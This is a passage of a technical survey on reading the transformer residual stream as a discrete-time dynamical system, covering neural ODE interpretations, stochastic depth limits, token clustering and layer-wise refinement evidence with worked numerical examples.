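# The transformer residual stream as a discrete-time dynamical system across layers

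## The residual stream and what it means to treat layers as time steps

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to each token's vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into scores for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each token's vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers.

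The residual stream is a vector that changes a little at each layer, so it resembles the state of a dynamical system, with depth in the role of time. Treating it as one lets us use a large body of mathematics about stability, eigenvalues and prediction. We can also measure how much of a token's path through the layers a simple linear rule predicts, though the answer depends on what we count as the state, the rule and the step.

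### Inside one block

A block is one transformer layer, and it has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it forms a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, then works on each token alone, applying a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. Most current models use the "pre-norm" arrangement, in which each part receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. In slightly different symbols, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, write this for token t at layer l as

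h′_t(l) = h_t(l) + Attn_l( norm(h_1(l)), …, norm(h_t(l)) )

h_t(l+1) = h′_t(l) + MLP_l( norm(h′_t(l)) )

The norm here is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Calling the sum of the two outputs f_l shortens the block to

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The term f_l(h(l)) is the update, and it contains all the nonlinearity. The sequence h(0), h(1), …, h(L) is the token's trajectory. Substituting each step into the next gives h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + … + f_{L−1}(h(L−1)), so the last state is the token's initial embedding plus the updates from all the blocks.

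Papers differ in what they count as one step. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) treats each attention part and each feed-forward part as a separate layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) likewise records two states per block in Llama 3.1 8B, or 64 states across its 32 blocks. A per-step measurement from such a paper covers half a block, and it will usually look smoother than one that covers a whole block.

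### What counts as the state

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the textbook definition in *Chaos in reason*. A discrete-time dynamical system has a state x, a point in a space of possible states, and a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)). The system is deterministic if the present state fixes the future.

A token's vector at one layer does not by itself determine its vector at the next. In Llama, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the two vectors differ after the first block because attention has added information from different contexts.

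The update equation h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)) holds exactly when the state h includes all the tokens together. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) writes it this way, with h as a matrix of T tokens by d coordinates. But for a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, this joint state has about four million numbers, and a general linear map on it would have some 17 trillion entries, too many to fit from data. Empirical work therefore mostly follows single tokens and has to deal with the neighbouring tokens in some other way.

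Dhor and Chen treat whatever attention adds at layer l as an outside input, u(l), so a token's vector follows h(l+1) = F_l(h(l), u(l)). Control theory has long used this form for machines that someone steers, whose state evolves under its own rule while an input pushes it. Strictly, though, an input comes from outside the system, and attention's output depends partly on the token's own vector, which helps set the weights of attention's average and also contributes to it.

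Dhor and Chen measured how much the attention output depends on the token's state. A linear regression on a set of features of the state explained 8% of the output's squared variation in GPT-2 small, 22% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Qwen3-8B-Base. A few directions of the output are still almost functions of the state, since the best-matched single direction correlated with it at 0.82, 0.96 and 0.95 in the three models. When they removed the predictable part before fitting their linear model, the model's eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the difference between two halves of the same data. The two conventions therefore describe different systems, and Dhor and Chen leave the choice between them open. The low percentages may understate the dependence, because a regression on a limited set of features can miss what a richer set would pick up.

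### The rule, the step and the end of time

Each block has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. Jaca and colleagues therefore call the map across layers non-autonomous, since an autonomous system applies the same rule every time. Dhor and Chen use "autonomous" differently, for the part of the dynamics that runs without the attention input. Their formal definition drops the layer index from the feed-forward map, even though they fit each layer separately. Adding the layer number to the state always gives a single rule formally, but that rule is just a list of L different rules with an instruction to take the next one, so it doesn't define a single set of eigenvalues for the system.

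The looped designs described in *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) are an exception because they pass the stream through the same middle group of layers more than once. Each full pass through that group is a repeated step, although the layers within it still differ from each other.

The block equation has no term for step length. The layer index rises by one, the update is added with coefficient one, and any step length placed in front of f_l can be absorbed into the weights of f_l. Treating the layers as a discretised differential equation therefore requires an externally chosen step length. One can directly measure the distance between successive states, which Fernando and Guitchounts call the "velocity". They found it smaller across attention than across the feed-forward part. This is a distance per recorded step, so recording the state only once per block would change the velocity.

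A transformer also has a finite number of layers. An attractor is a set that trajectories approach in the long run, and a Lyapunov exponent is a long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Both are defined as time goes to infinity, so neither strictly applies to a trajectory of 32 steps. Fernando and Guitchounts are right to call the dynamics in the lower layers only "attractor-like".

Tokens can also be treated as time steps, since a language model produces text one token at a time and each new token needs its own pass through all the layers. Jaca and colleagues call the path of one token through the layers "vertical" and the path of the newest token's state at a fixed layer, as the text grows, "horizontal". The horizontal path uses the same network at every step and can run for thousands of steps. Most of their evidence for chaos in language models comes from horizontal paths,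 so it bears only indirectly on what happens across layers.

### Designs in which one vector is not enough

Everything so far assumes one residual vector per token. Several models from 2026 no longer have that. Hyper-connections widen the stream into n parallel vectors, often four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write one layer as

x(l+1) = H_res x(l) + H_postᵀ F( H_pre x(l) )

where x(l) is now a matrix of n rows. H_pre combines the rows into the single vector that attention or the feed-forward part takes as input, H_post distributes the output back over the rows, and H_res mixes the rows with each other. The old state no longer passes through untouched: over many layers it gets multiplied by a long product of mixing matrices. In a model of 27 billion parameters with unconstrained mixing, Xie and colleagues measured worst-case gains of up to 3,000 from that product, where a plain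 residual stream would have exactly 1. Their remedy restricts H_res to non-negative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, so that the average over the streams passes through unchanged.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts this constrained form, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version with four streams. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) also widens the stream to four branches but drops the mixing matrix and adds a gate on the input side. These changes affect the dynamical reading only slightly. A token's state becomes four vectors instead of one, and the next state still depends on the present one plus attention. The changes are a bigger problem for interpretability methods, most of which, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out, assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

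Attention Residuals, the Kimi Team's design, goes further by making each layer's input a weighted average of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that the layer computes for each token. The input to layer l+1 is no longer the input to layer l plus an update. Two tokens could have identical inputs at layer 20 and the same neighbours, yet have different inputs at layer 21 because their outputs at layer 5 differed. The state therefore has to include all the earlier outputs, and it grows by one vector per layer. Another version reduces the overhead by summing the outputs within groups of layers and keeping about eight such sums, which caps the growth. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 on Attention Residuals. One can still record the sequence of layer inputs in such a model as a trajectory, but this captures only part of the state.

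### Growth, similarity and outliers

Three properties of ordinary residual streams affect almost every measurement of them. One is that the vectors get longer with depth. Dhor and Chen found growth by a factor of 4.3 across the layers they analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Pre-norm helps explain this growth. Attention receives normalised copies of the vectors, so doubling every vector in the stream would leave its output the same, and an update of fixed size changes the stream proportionally less as the stream grows. According to *Attention Residuals*, later layers learn larger outputs to keep their influence. Pooling states from all depths therefore gives later states more weight. With growth by a factor of 4.4, a late state contributes about 19 times as much as an early one to a sum of squares.

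Neighbouring states also resemble each other closely. Fernando and Guitchounts followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and correlated each coordinate with itself one half-block later. The correlations typically exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The updates also grew longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. These findings are compatible because a longer update can still be a small fraction of a much longer state. For example, if the state is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.995, even though the update is orthogonal to the old state.

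The residual stream also contains massive activations, which are a few coordinates with values thousands of times the median. They appear in the same positions across inputs, mostly on the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarises earlier measurements by Sun and colleagues, who found that these values appear within the first few layers and stay nearly constant afterwards, and that setting the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. Researchers disagree about whether transformers need them. Some changes to the attention mechanism shrink them with little harm to performance, which suggests they are a side effect of the architecture. But when Vemula gave small models a separate, protected stream for the final readout, the outlier formed there too, although its largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 in a standard model.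 Those models had 160 and 290 million parameters, so the result is suggestive at best for large ones. The dispute hardly matters for measuring trajectories, because the outliers are present in ordinary models and distort averages.

### Singular values, rank and variance explained

A small example shows how tokens with large-norm states can distort averages. Suppose four tokens have the states (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) at some layer. Their mean is zero. The first two lie on one line through the origin at distance 5, and the other two lie on a perpendicular line at distance 1. If these states are the rows of a matrix, its singular values measure the spread along each line. Their squares are the sums of squared distances, 25 + 25 = 50 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the singular values are about 7.07 and 1.41. Fernando and Guitchounts use the standard formula for the share of variance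 that direction k explains, σ_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Here the first direction explains 50/52, or 96%, of the variance.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This matrix has rank two, but one singular value is much larger than the other. Effective rank accounts for this difference. One common formula, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where σ ranges over the singular values, gives 1.08. Dhor and Chen report an effective rank of 10.8, out of a possible 4,096, for the attention outputs at a middle layer of Qwen3-8B-Base.

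A matrix that acts as a map also has singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors. The map turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. Suppose the next block's update is the current state rotated by 90 degrees and shrunk to a fifth of its length. The state (4, 3) then receives the update (−0.6, 0.8) and moves to (3.4, 3.8). Both singular values of this update map are 0.2, so it scales vectors in every direction equally.

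Variance explained, written R², is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Subtracting the mean is what "centred" refers to; the uncentred version compares the errors with the raw sum of squares. The squared lengths of the four new states sum to 54.08 and those of the four updates to 2.08, which gives these centred scores:

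| Prediction | R² for the next state | R² for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Next state equals present state (identity baseline) | 0.962 | 0 |
| Best rank-one map for the update | 0.999 | 0.962 |
| Full linear map for the update | 1 | 1 |

The identity baseline contains no information about the block and still scores 0.96, because the states barely move. A near-linearity score between adjacent layers therefore means little without this baseline's score on the same data. In the second row, a rank-one map captures 96% of an update whose true map has rank two with equal singular values. It succeeds because the data lie mostly along one direction, and it would fail on states that lay along the other. A low-rank map can predict well because of how the model's states are distributed, even when the layer's own map has no low-rank structure.

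If we add 20 to the first coordinate of every state, before and after the block, a prediction that ignores its input and always returns the average next state has an uncentred R² of 0.967 and a centred R² of zero. Centring removes the effect of a constant offset like this one, but not that of a massive activation on a single token. If we add a fifth token at (1000, 0) to the original four and the block leaves it unchanged, a prediction that is correct for that token and zero for all the others has a centred R² of 0.9999.

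## Layers as steps of a differential equation

The block equation has no step length of its own, so to read the layers as a differential equation we have to supply one. The usual choice comes from Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. Suppose a state h changes at a rate that depends on the state and the time, dh/dt = F(h, t). Euler's method treats the rate as constant over a short interval dt, takes one straight step, and recomputes the rate at the new point:

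h(t + dt) = h(t) + dt · F(h(t), t)

Euler's method approximates the solution of dx/dt = F(x, t) by repeating the step x(t + dt) = x(t) + dt·F(x(t), t). If L steps cover the time from 0 to 1, then dt = 1/L. A residual block, h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)), is one such step if we define F at time l/L as L·f_l. Taking more steps brings the approximation closer to the true solution. For dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1, the true value at time 1 is 2.718; four steps give 2.44 and 32 steps give 2.68.

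This definition of F works for any stack of residual layers, even one with random weights, because it fixes F at only L moments and leaves it free in between. The match in form is therefore not evidence for the substantive claim, which is that a trained network's path stays close to the solution of an equation whose F varies smoothly with time.

### From image classifiers to tokens

Weinan E's *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017) discussed using continuous dynamical systems to model the high-dimensional functions in machine learning, and connected the idea to deep learning. Haber and Ruthotto, in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), added an explicit step length that multiplies each update of a residual network (ResNet), the image-recognition design that introduced the additive stream. They wanted the network to be stable, meaning that a small change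 to the input doesn't grow into a large change in the output. Their differential equation is stable if the weights change slowly with depth and the eigenvalues λ of F's Jacobian have no positive real part. The discrete network with step length s also needs |1 + sλ| ≤ 1.

The stability condition is stricter for discrete steps than for the continuous equation. Haber and Ruthotto sent points in the plane through ten identical layers with step length s = 0.1. With eigenvalues of 2 the points flew apart, and with −2 they collapsed towards the origin. They preferred a matrix with eigenvalues ±i, which rotates the points. In continuous time this rotation preserves distances, but near the origin each Euler step multiplies a vector's length by |1 + 0.1i| ≈ 1.005, which lengthens it by about 5% over ten layers. With a step length of one, the vector would grow by 41% at every layer.

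Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the fixed layers with a neural network that computes F and a standard solver that sets the number of steps. They trained the model with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and recomputes the intermediate states along the way instead of storing them. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the model had an error rate of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a small ResNet, with 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million. The solver needed more evaluations of F as training went on, presumably because F became more complicated. The model is continuous by construction, so its success doesn't show whether an ordinary network with separate layers behaves like a continuous one.

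All of this concerned a single state vector. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, extended it to transformers by treating each token as a particle:

dx_i/dt = F(x_i, [x_1, …, x_n], t) + G(x_i, t)

F describes the pull of the other particles and corresponds to attention. G moves each particle on its own and corresponds to the feed-forward part. One standard way to solve such an equation is to take an Euler step with F and then, from the resulting point, an Euler step with G. A transformer block applies attention and the feed-forward part in the same order. The step length cancels because Lu and colleagues define F and G as the attention and feed-forward outputs divided by the step length.

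Lu and colleagues then borrowed a more accurate scheme from numerical analysis, which takes half a step with G (the feed-forward part), a full step with F (attention) and another half step with G. The resulting layer has a feed-forward part on each side of attention, and it beat the standard transformer on their language tasks at equal parameter counts. They call this result consistent with the theory, but the scheme's higher-order accuracy is a shaky explanation for it.

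Order here means the power of the step length γ in the error of one step. The better scheme has an error of order γ³ instead of γ², but only if each part solves its own equation exactly. The network uses Euler steps inside the scheme, and an expansion to second order then leaves an error of γ²(½F′F + ¼G′G), where the primes denote Jacobians, so the error is again of order γ². The network's weights are also learned directly in discrete form, so there is no prior equation to solve more accurately. The new layer may be better for reasons unrelated to numerical accuracy.

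### When the path becomes smooth

For a deep network to approach a smooth path as its depth L grows, its updates have to shrink like 1/L, and neighbouring layers have to do nearly the same thing. Both conditions describe a family of networks of increasing depth, so measuring the updates in a single 32-layer model cannot show whether their size follows 1/L or some other law.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out how much depends on the similarity of the layers. They put 1/L in front of each update and compared the network with any smooth F that agrees with the layers at the L moments. Euler's method errs because the rate changes during a step. If C bounds the acceleration, each step errs by at most C/(2L²), and L steps together by C/(2L). Later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones. If K bounds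 how sharply F varies with the state, the full bound is

gap ≤ C (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

This bound may not vanish with depth, because C can grow with L. When neighbouring layers apply quite different updates, F must change from one to the other within a time of 1/L, so the acceleration is of order L and the bound stops shrinking.

Sander and colleagues show that the gap between a network and its differential equation can persist at any depth. Suppose the weight θ alternates between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each of the L layers adds θ²/L to a scalar that starts at 0. The network ends at 1. A differential equation that interpolates the weights linearly passes through θ = 0 between every two layers, so θ² averages 1/3 and the equation ends at 1/3, however many layers there are. If we interpolate the updates instead, the equation ends at 1, because the updates are all equal. Whether a network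 matches a differential equation can therefore depend on which equation we choose.

They also proved a positive result for layers whose update is linear in the state. If the loss and the weights start small, and neighbouring layers start within a distance of order 1/L of each other, training keeps them that close, and the network converges to a differential equation at rate 1/L. The smoothness in this result comes from the initialisation, and training preserves it. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which normally start from independent random weights. *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021), a follow-up to the particle picture, notes that they also parameterise attention and the feed-forward part separately in each layer.

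The state can also change smoothly across layers without changing linearly as a function of its earlier value. For example, dx/dt = x² has smooth solutions that small Euler steps follow well, but no single linear map takes every starting value to its value at a later time. Even a perfect match with a differential equation would therefore not establish how much a linear model can predict.

### Independent weights and the stochastic limit

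If each layer draws its weights independently, updates of size 1/L mostly cancel. Updates of size 1/√L don't, and they lead to a different limit. Take a scalar x that starts at 1, and let each of 100 layers add α·w·x, where w is the layer's weight and α the scale. The final values are:

| Weights | α = 1/L = 0.01 | α = 1/√L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| w = +1 in every layer | 2.70 | 13,781 |
| Random signs, 55 of them plus | 1.10 | 1.65 |
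| Random signs, 50 of them plus | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Random signs, 45 of them plus | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The range from 45 to 55 plus signs covers one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so these are ordinary draws. As depth grows, equal weights with α = 1/L give the equation dx/dt = x, and the final value tends to 2.718. Random signs with α = 1/L leave x at 1 in the limit. With α = 1/√L, the final value stays random at any depth, and the path approaches the solution of the stochastic differential equation dx = x dW. Here W is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. Such a path is continuous but has no velocity at any moment, because quadrupling the number of layers halves each step but cuts dt to a quarter, which doubles the measured speed.

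The randomness comes from drawing the weights. Once they are fixed, the network is deterministic and applies the same weights to every token. At every layer, the value of a token that starts at 2 is exactly twice that of a token that starts at 1.

A trained language model could resemble either limit. *Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) tests this in GPT-2 by comparing the sum of the squared lengths of all the updates with the squared distance from start to finish. If L updates of length 1/L all point the same way, the sum is 1/L and the squared distance is 1. If the updates point in independent directions, the two quantities are about equal. At initialisation, the sum was about a hundred times the squared length of the input embedding, so random steps dominated the path. After training, the squared distance substantially exceeded the sum, so updates at different depths had partly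 aligned, but the sum was still large. Trained GPT-2 therefore falls between a smooth path and a random walk. The measurements come from individual runs, and the ratio at initialisation depends partly on how small the embeddings start.

In Zhou and Bordelon's theory, the limit also depends on the network's shape, specifically the width of the residual stream divided by the total number of hidden units in all the layers. If this ratio tends to zero, the random contributions average out and leave a smooth equation, but if it stays positive, the limit is stochastic. A feed-forward part usually has four times as many hidden units as the stream has coordinates, which makes the ratio 1/(4L) for L layers, so adding layers under their scaling pushes a model towards the smooth limit. They consider this undesirable because it can remove useful diversity among the coordinates. On two small tasks, they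 estimate that scaling with the ratio fixed reaches the same training loss with 20% fewer parameters.

### Tokens that cluster

Using the particle picture, Geshkovski and colleagues proved that tokens cluster over long times around limiting objects determined by their initial values, according to the summary in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025). Later work extended this to attention with layer normalisation and found metastability, in which tokens stay in a temporary arrangement for a long time.

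Two tokens on a circle of radius one are enough to see why. Set all of attention's weight matrices to the identity and leave out the feed-forward part. Each token then moves towards a weighted average of both, and normalisation keeps it on the circle. If θ is the angle between them, it shrinks at the rate

dθ/dt = −2w sin θ, with w = e^(β cos θ) / (e^β + e^(β cos θ))

Here w is the attention each token gives to the other, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. The tokens always merge unless they start exactly opposite each other, where sin θ is zero and they stay in place until any small perturbation makes them merge. The time they take to merge depends heavily on β. At 90 degrees and β = 1, the angle closes at 0.54 radians per unit of time. At β = 10 the rate is 0.00009. If one layer counts as one unit, 32 layers would then close the angle by about 0.003 radians, so the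 theorem about the final state, though true, would be irrelevant to a model of that depth.

These results typically assume that every layer has the same weights, or at least that the weights are not random. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption for the value matrix, which transforms what attention gathers. In their model, each layer draws a fresh random value matrix, the updates have size 1/√L, and normalisation returns every token to the unit sphere. They proved that the paths converge to a stochastic differential equation in which all tokens share the same noise. Two tokens can end up either together or exactly opposite each other. The opposite arrangement has positive probability, whereas the deterministic model reaches it only from a perfectly balanced start. Which regime applies depends on β and on the dimension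 of the token vectors. In both outcomes the tokens lie on a single line through the origin, so the states still move towards low rank.

The proof about final arrangements covers only two tokens. For more tokens, Fedorov and colleagues have simulations in which opposite groups persist. The model keeps the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, fixed across layers. It also leaves out the feed-forward parts on the grounds that they don't mix tokens. This omission matters for clustering because a map that acts on each token separately can still move two nearby tokens farther apart. The theorem describes the network at initialisation. Fedorov and colleagues cite experiments in which training adds a deterministic component that is strongly correlated across layers, which fits what Zhou and Bordelon saw in GPT-2.

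### What a smooth flow would rule out

If F doesn't vary too sharply with the state, exactly one solution passes through each point at each time. Different paths therefore never meet, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the whole transformation is invertible. With discrete steps, paths can meet or cross. The flow of dx/dt = −1.5x takes 1 and 2 to 0.22 and 0.45 after one unit of time, preserving their order, but a single Euler step of length one takes them to −0.5 and −1, reversing it. A block always maps different states to different states if its updates for any two states differ by less than the states do. Updates scaled by 1/L meet this condition once the network is deep enough.

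Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer ResNets on functions of one variable. The inputs' paths through the layers were smooth and didn't cross when the target was x²/2, but they were jagged and crossed when it was −x²/2. The second network had learned to reverse the order of positive inputs, which the flow of a one-dimensional differential equation can't do.

They also tried to run image classifiers backwards. Their method recovers an earlier state by subtracting the update computed at the later state, which is nearly right if the two states are close. Training a standard 101-layer ResNet with these recovered states failed on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, even though they used them in only a stretch of 23 blocks. The method worked on much deeper networks first trained with shared weights. After they untied the weights and continued training with 100 blocks per stage, accuracy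 rose from 73.1% to 75.1%. But this success is weak evidence for a differential equation, because their error bound for the recovery requires small, well-behaved updates but not similar neighbouring layers.

In language models, a test for crossing paths must use the joint state of all the tokens. The two occurrences of "bank" start at the same vector and separate after one block, which is possible in a flow on the joint state but not in a flow on single-token states. Two paths will rarely meet by chance in thousands of dimensions, so a failure to observe crossings would be weak evidence that paths cannot cross. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, stretch small perturbations more, which weighs against the guarantee that paths do not cross.

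If the layers follow a smooth flow, adding more of them should change the output little. To test this, each update has to shrink as the number of layers grows, because copying every block of an ordinary transformer at full size would run the model for twice the time. Using 1/L scaling and shared weights, Sander and colleagues moved the weights of a shallow ResNet into deeper ones and kept accuracy above 94.5% on CIFAR-10, but they had designed that network to be smooth. Zhou and Bordelon split the wide blocks of simple residual networks into more and narrower layers, and the outputs converged as the division became finer. In their small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text, however, performance at equal parameter counts depended on the division between width and depth, and a single wide block reached the lowest training loss. They trained each shape separately, so this result concerns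 what a given shape learns and leaves open whether the layers of a finished model could be subdivided.

### Manifolds, attractors and energies

Some recent work uses ideas from physics beyond the Euler step. Farid reviews the correspondences between language models and nonlinear dynamics, labels each one as proved, measured or conjectured, and calls for finite-time versions of attractors and Lyapunov exponents.

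Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, prove that for any fixed set of token vectors, the usual attention weights minimise a free energy that balances high attention scores against an even spread of attention. In their dynamics, however, the attention weights evolve separately and relax towards the usual values. The weights therefore depend on an exponentially weighted history of past scores, while a real transformer block computes them afresh from the present states. In the main version of the theory, the token vectors also carry momenta, which have no counterpart in a transformer. The theory covers one attention head with fixed weights and no mask, so every token acts on every other. In a language model, later tokens never affect earlier ones, so no other token affects the first. The theorems establish that these systems have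 well-behaved solutions that dissipate energy, but not that the systems describe a trained model.

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, make the more empirical claim that hidden states move on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, divided into basins of attraction. They write the motion as the downhill slope of a "semantic potential" plus a forcing term from context. Any update fits that equation because the forcing term can absorb whatever the slope doesn't explain. They acknowledge part of this problem, calling the potential phenomenological and saying that nobody can derive it from the weights.

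Their evidence also concerns the path across tokens, which Jaca and colleagues call the horizontal direction, rather than the path across layers. Their continuity measure is the average distance between the final-layer states of successive tokens, and their other measures also use final-layer states. These measures predict the quality of the generated text after controlling for sampling settings, so they may be useful for monitoring, but they can't show that states move smoothly from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues' test for a low-dimensional surface was whether a few principal components explain over 85% of the variance. In the pooled data, three components explained 81.3%. Each individual sequence passed, but the published algorithm chooses the number of components to reach 85%, which would make passing automatic.

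The evidence for attractors is that the final-layer states form clusters, with an average separation score of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Clusters show where states gather, but to test for attraction, one would have to push a state away and see whether it returns. Zhang and colleagues report that the real sequences separate better than copies with the time order shuffled. But the clustering method they name ignores order, so shuffling whole states should leave the score unchanged apart from noise in the algorithm.

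## Layers as repeated refinement of one estimate

In the refinement reading, the state at every layer is an estimate of one fixed target, such as the next token, and each update reduces the estimate's error. A differential equation doesn't include this claim, since it describes how the state moves between layers but not whether it moves closer to an answer. Stating the claim exactly requires a measure of error and a readout, a rule that turns a state into an estimate. Refinement then means that the error is smaller after each layer than before it, at least on average over many inputs.

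This condition doesn't require smoothness. If the target is 10 and the successive estimates are 0, 16, 7, 11 and 9.5, the updates reverse direction every time, but the error falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0.5. A point that circles its target at a constant distance follows a smooth differential equation but never improves.

### Two definitions from image classifiers

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed the idea to explain some odd results with ResNets. Veit and colleagues had deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. In VGG, an older design without an additive stream, deleting any layer raised the error on ten-class images to around 90%, the level of random guessing. In a ResNet, deleting a single layer did little harm, and neither did many reorderings of the layers. These results are hard to reconcile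 with the textbook picture, in which every layer builds new features from the previous layer's, because a missing layer should then leave the next one with input it can't use.

Greff and colleagues suggested that a whole run of blocks works on one set of features. Let A be the value a feature finally reaches and a(k) its value after block k. Their definition requires the error to average zero over inputs:

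E[a(k) − A] = 0

This makes a(k) an unbiased estimate of A, and later blocks should reduce its spread. Subtracting the condition for one block from that for the next shows that the updates must also average zero. Greff and colleagues also used the definition to derive highway networks, a predecessor of ResNets in which a learned gate mixes the old value with a newly computed one. If the two values have independent errors, the best mix weights each in proportion to the other's variance. With variances of 1 for the old value and 3 for the new one, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the variance of the mixture falls to 0.75.

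They tested the definition on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. Such a network has four stages, each a group of blocks in which the state's size stays the same. In the first three stages, the mean error stayed near zero and the spread fell from block to block, while the fourth stage underestimated its features. If they used each stage's last output as the target, the natural choice since A is unknown, the falling spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random walk with zero-mean steps also gets closer to its endpoint as fewer steps remain.

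The definition fits transformers poorly. Adding unrelated noise to a fixed vector makes it longer on average, so states should get shorter as the noise shrinks, but residual streams get longer across layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) also point out that a transformer's average update may be far from zero, and that the network may rely on this constant part.

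Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, avoided these problems by defining refinement through the loss, the number that training minimises. Let Loss(h) be the loss when the final classifier reads the state h directly. For a short update,

Loss(h(l+1)) ≈ Loss(h(l)) + f_l(h(l)) · ∇Loss(h(l))

Here ∇Loss is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss, and the dot is the inner product. The neglected terms are of the order of the update's squared length. The total change in loss across all layers is roughly the sum of these inner products. Training lowers the final loss, so it pushes this sum down, and a block helps lower the sum if its update has a negative inner product with the gradient.

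On small colour images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block of four kinds of ResNet, most of all in the later blocks. But in two of the designs the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and deleting them ruined accuracy. The later blocks made small changes, which often corrected the classification of borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability flips the answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mostly learn new representations and later ones refine them, so the claim of refinement in this sense applied to only part of the network from the beginning.

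### The gradient test on a language model

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. It was also small, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude.

To estimate what cosines chance would produce, they compared pairs of vectors from a set of 250 random Gaussian vectors with as many coordinates as the gradient. Only 5% of these cosines fell below −0.0006, while nearly all the measured cosines did. The vectors have 8,388,608 coordinates because each covers a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 coordinates per token. The 95% is therefore a share of sequences, not of tokens. Suppose the cosines for single tokens had a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.016, which is what chance gives in 4,096 dimensions. If the tokens were independent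 and equally weighted, about 74% of them would have a negative cosine, but virtually every sequence would. The result is therefore compatible with many updates that make the prediction for their own token worse.

Gaussian vectors are also a lenient baseline because they spread evenly over all directions. Real updates and gradients concentrate in a few directions, which makes larger cosines likely by chance. The consistent sign could also come from a constant vector that the layer adds to every token. If that vector favours common words, it lowers the average loss without refining anything specific to the text. Pairing each update with the gradient from a different text would show how much of the alignment comes from this constant vector.

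A cosine of −0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, but even a perfect refinement step can have a cosine this small. For example, suppose the loss is 5,000x² + ½y² and the current point is (0.01, 1). The gradient there is (100, 1), and the step (−0.01, −1) goes straight to the minimum. The loss falls from 1 to 0, although the cosine between step and gradient is only −0.02. The first-order formula predicts a fall of 2, so it can also be inaccurate. The small cosines are therefore not evidence against refinement. They also don't show what the other 99.75% of the update does, and some of it may carry information that only later layers or later tokens use.

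Part of the result is almost guaranteed. A trained model's loss is lower at the last layer than at the first, so the inner products must sum to a negative number wherever the approximation holds. But training doesn't guarantee that every layer lowers the loss. A network could use 30 layers for preparation and improve its prediction only in the last two, though Pythia apparently doesn't.

### Deleting and swapping layers

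Belrose and colleagues also replaced each of Pythia's 32 layers, one at a time, with the identity, so that the state passed through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial, and replacing any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

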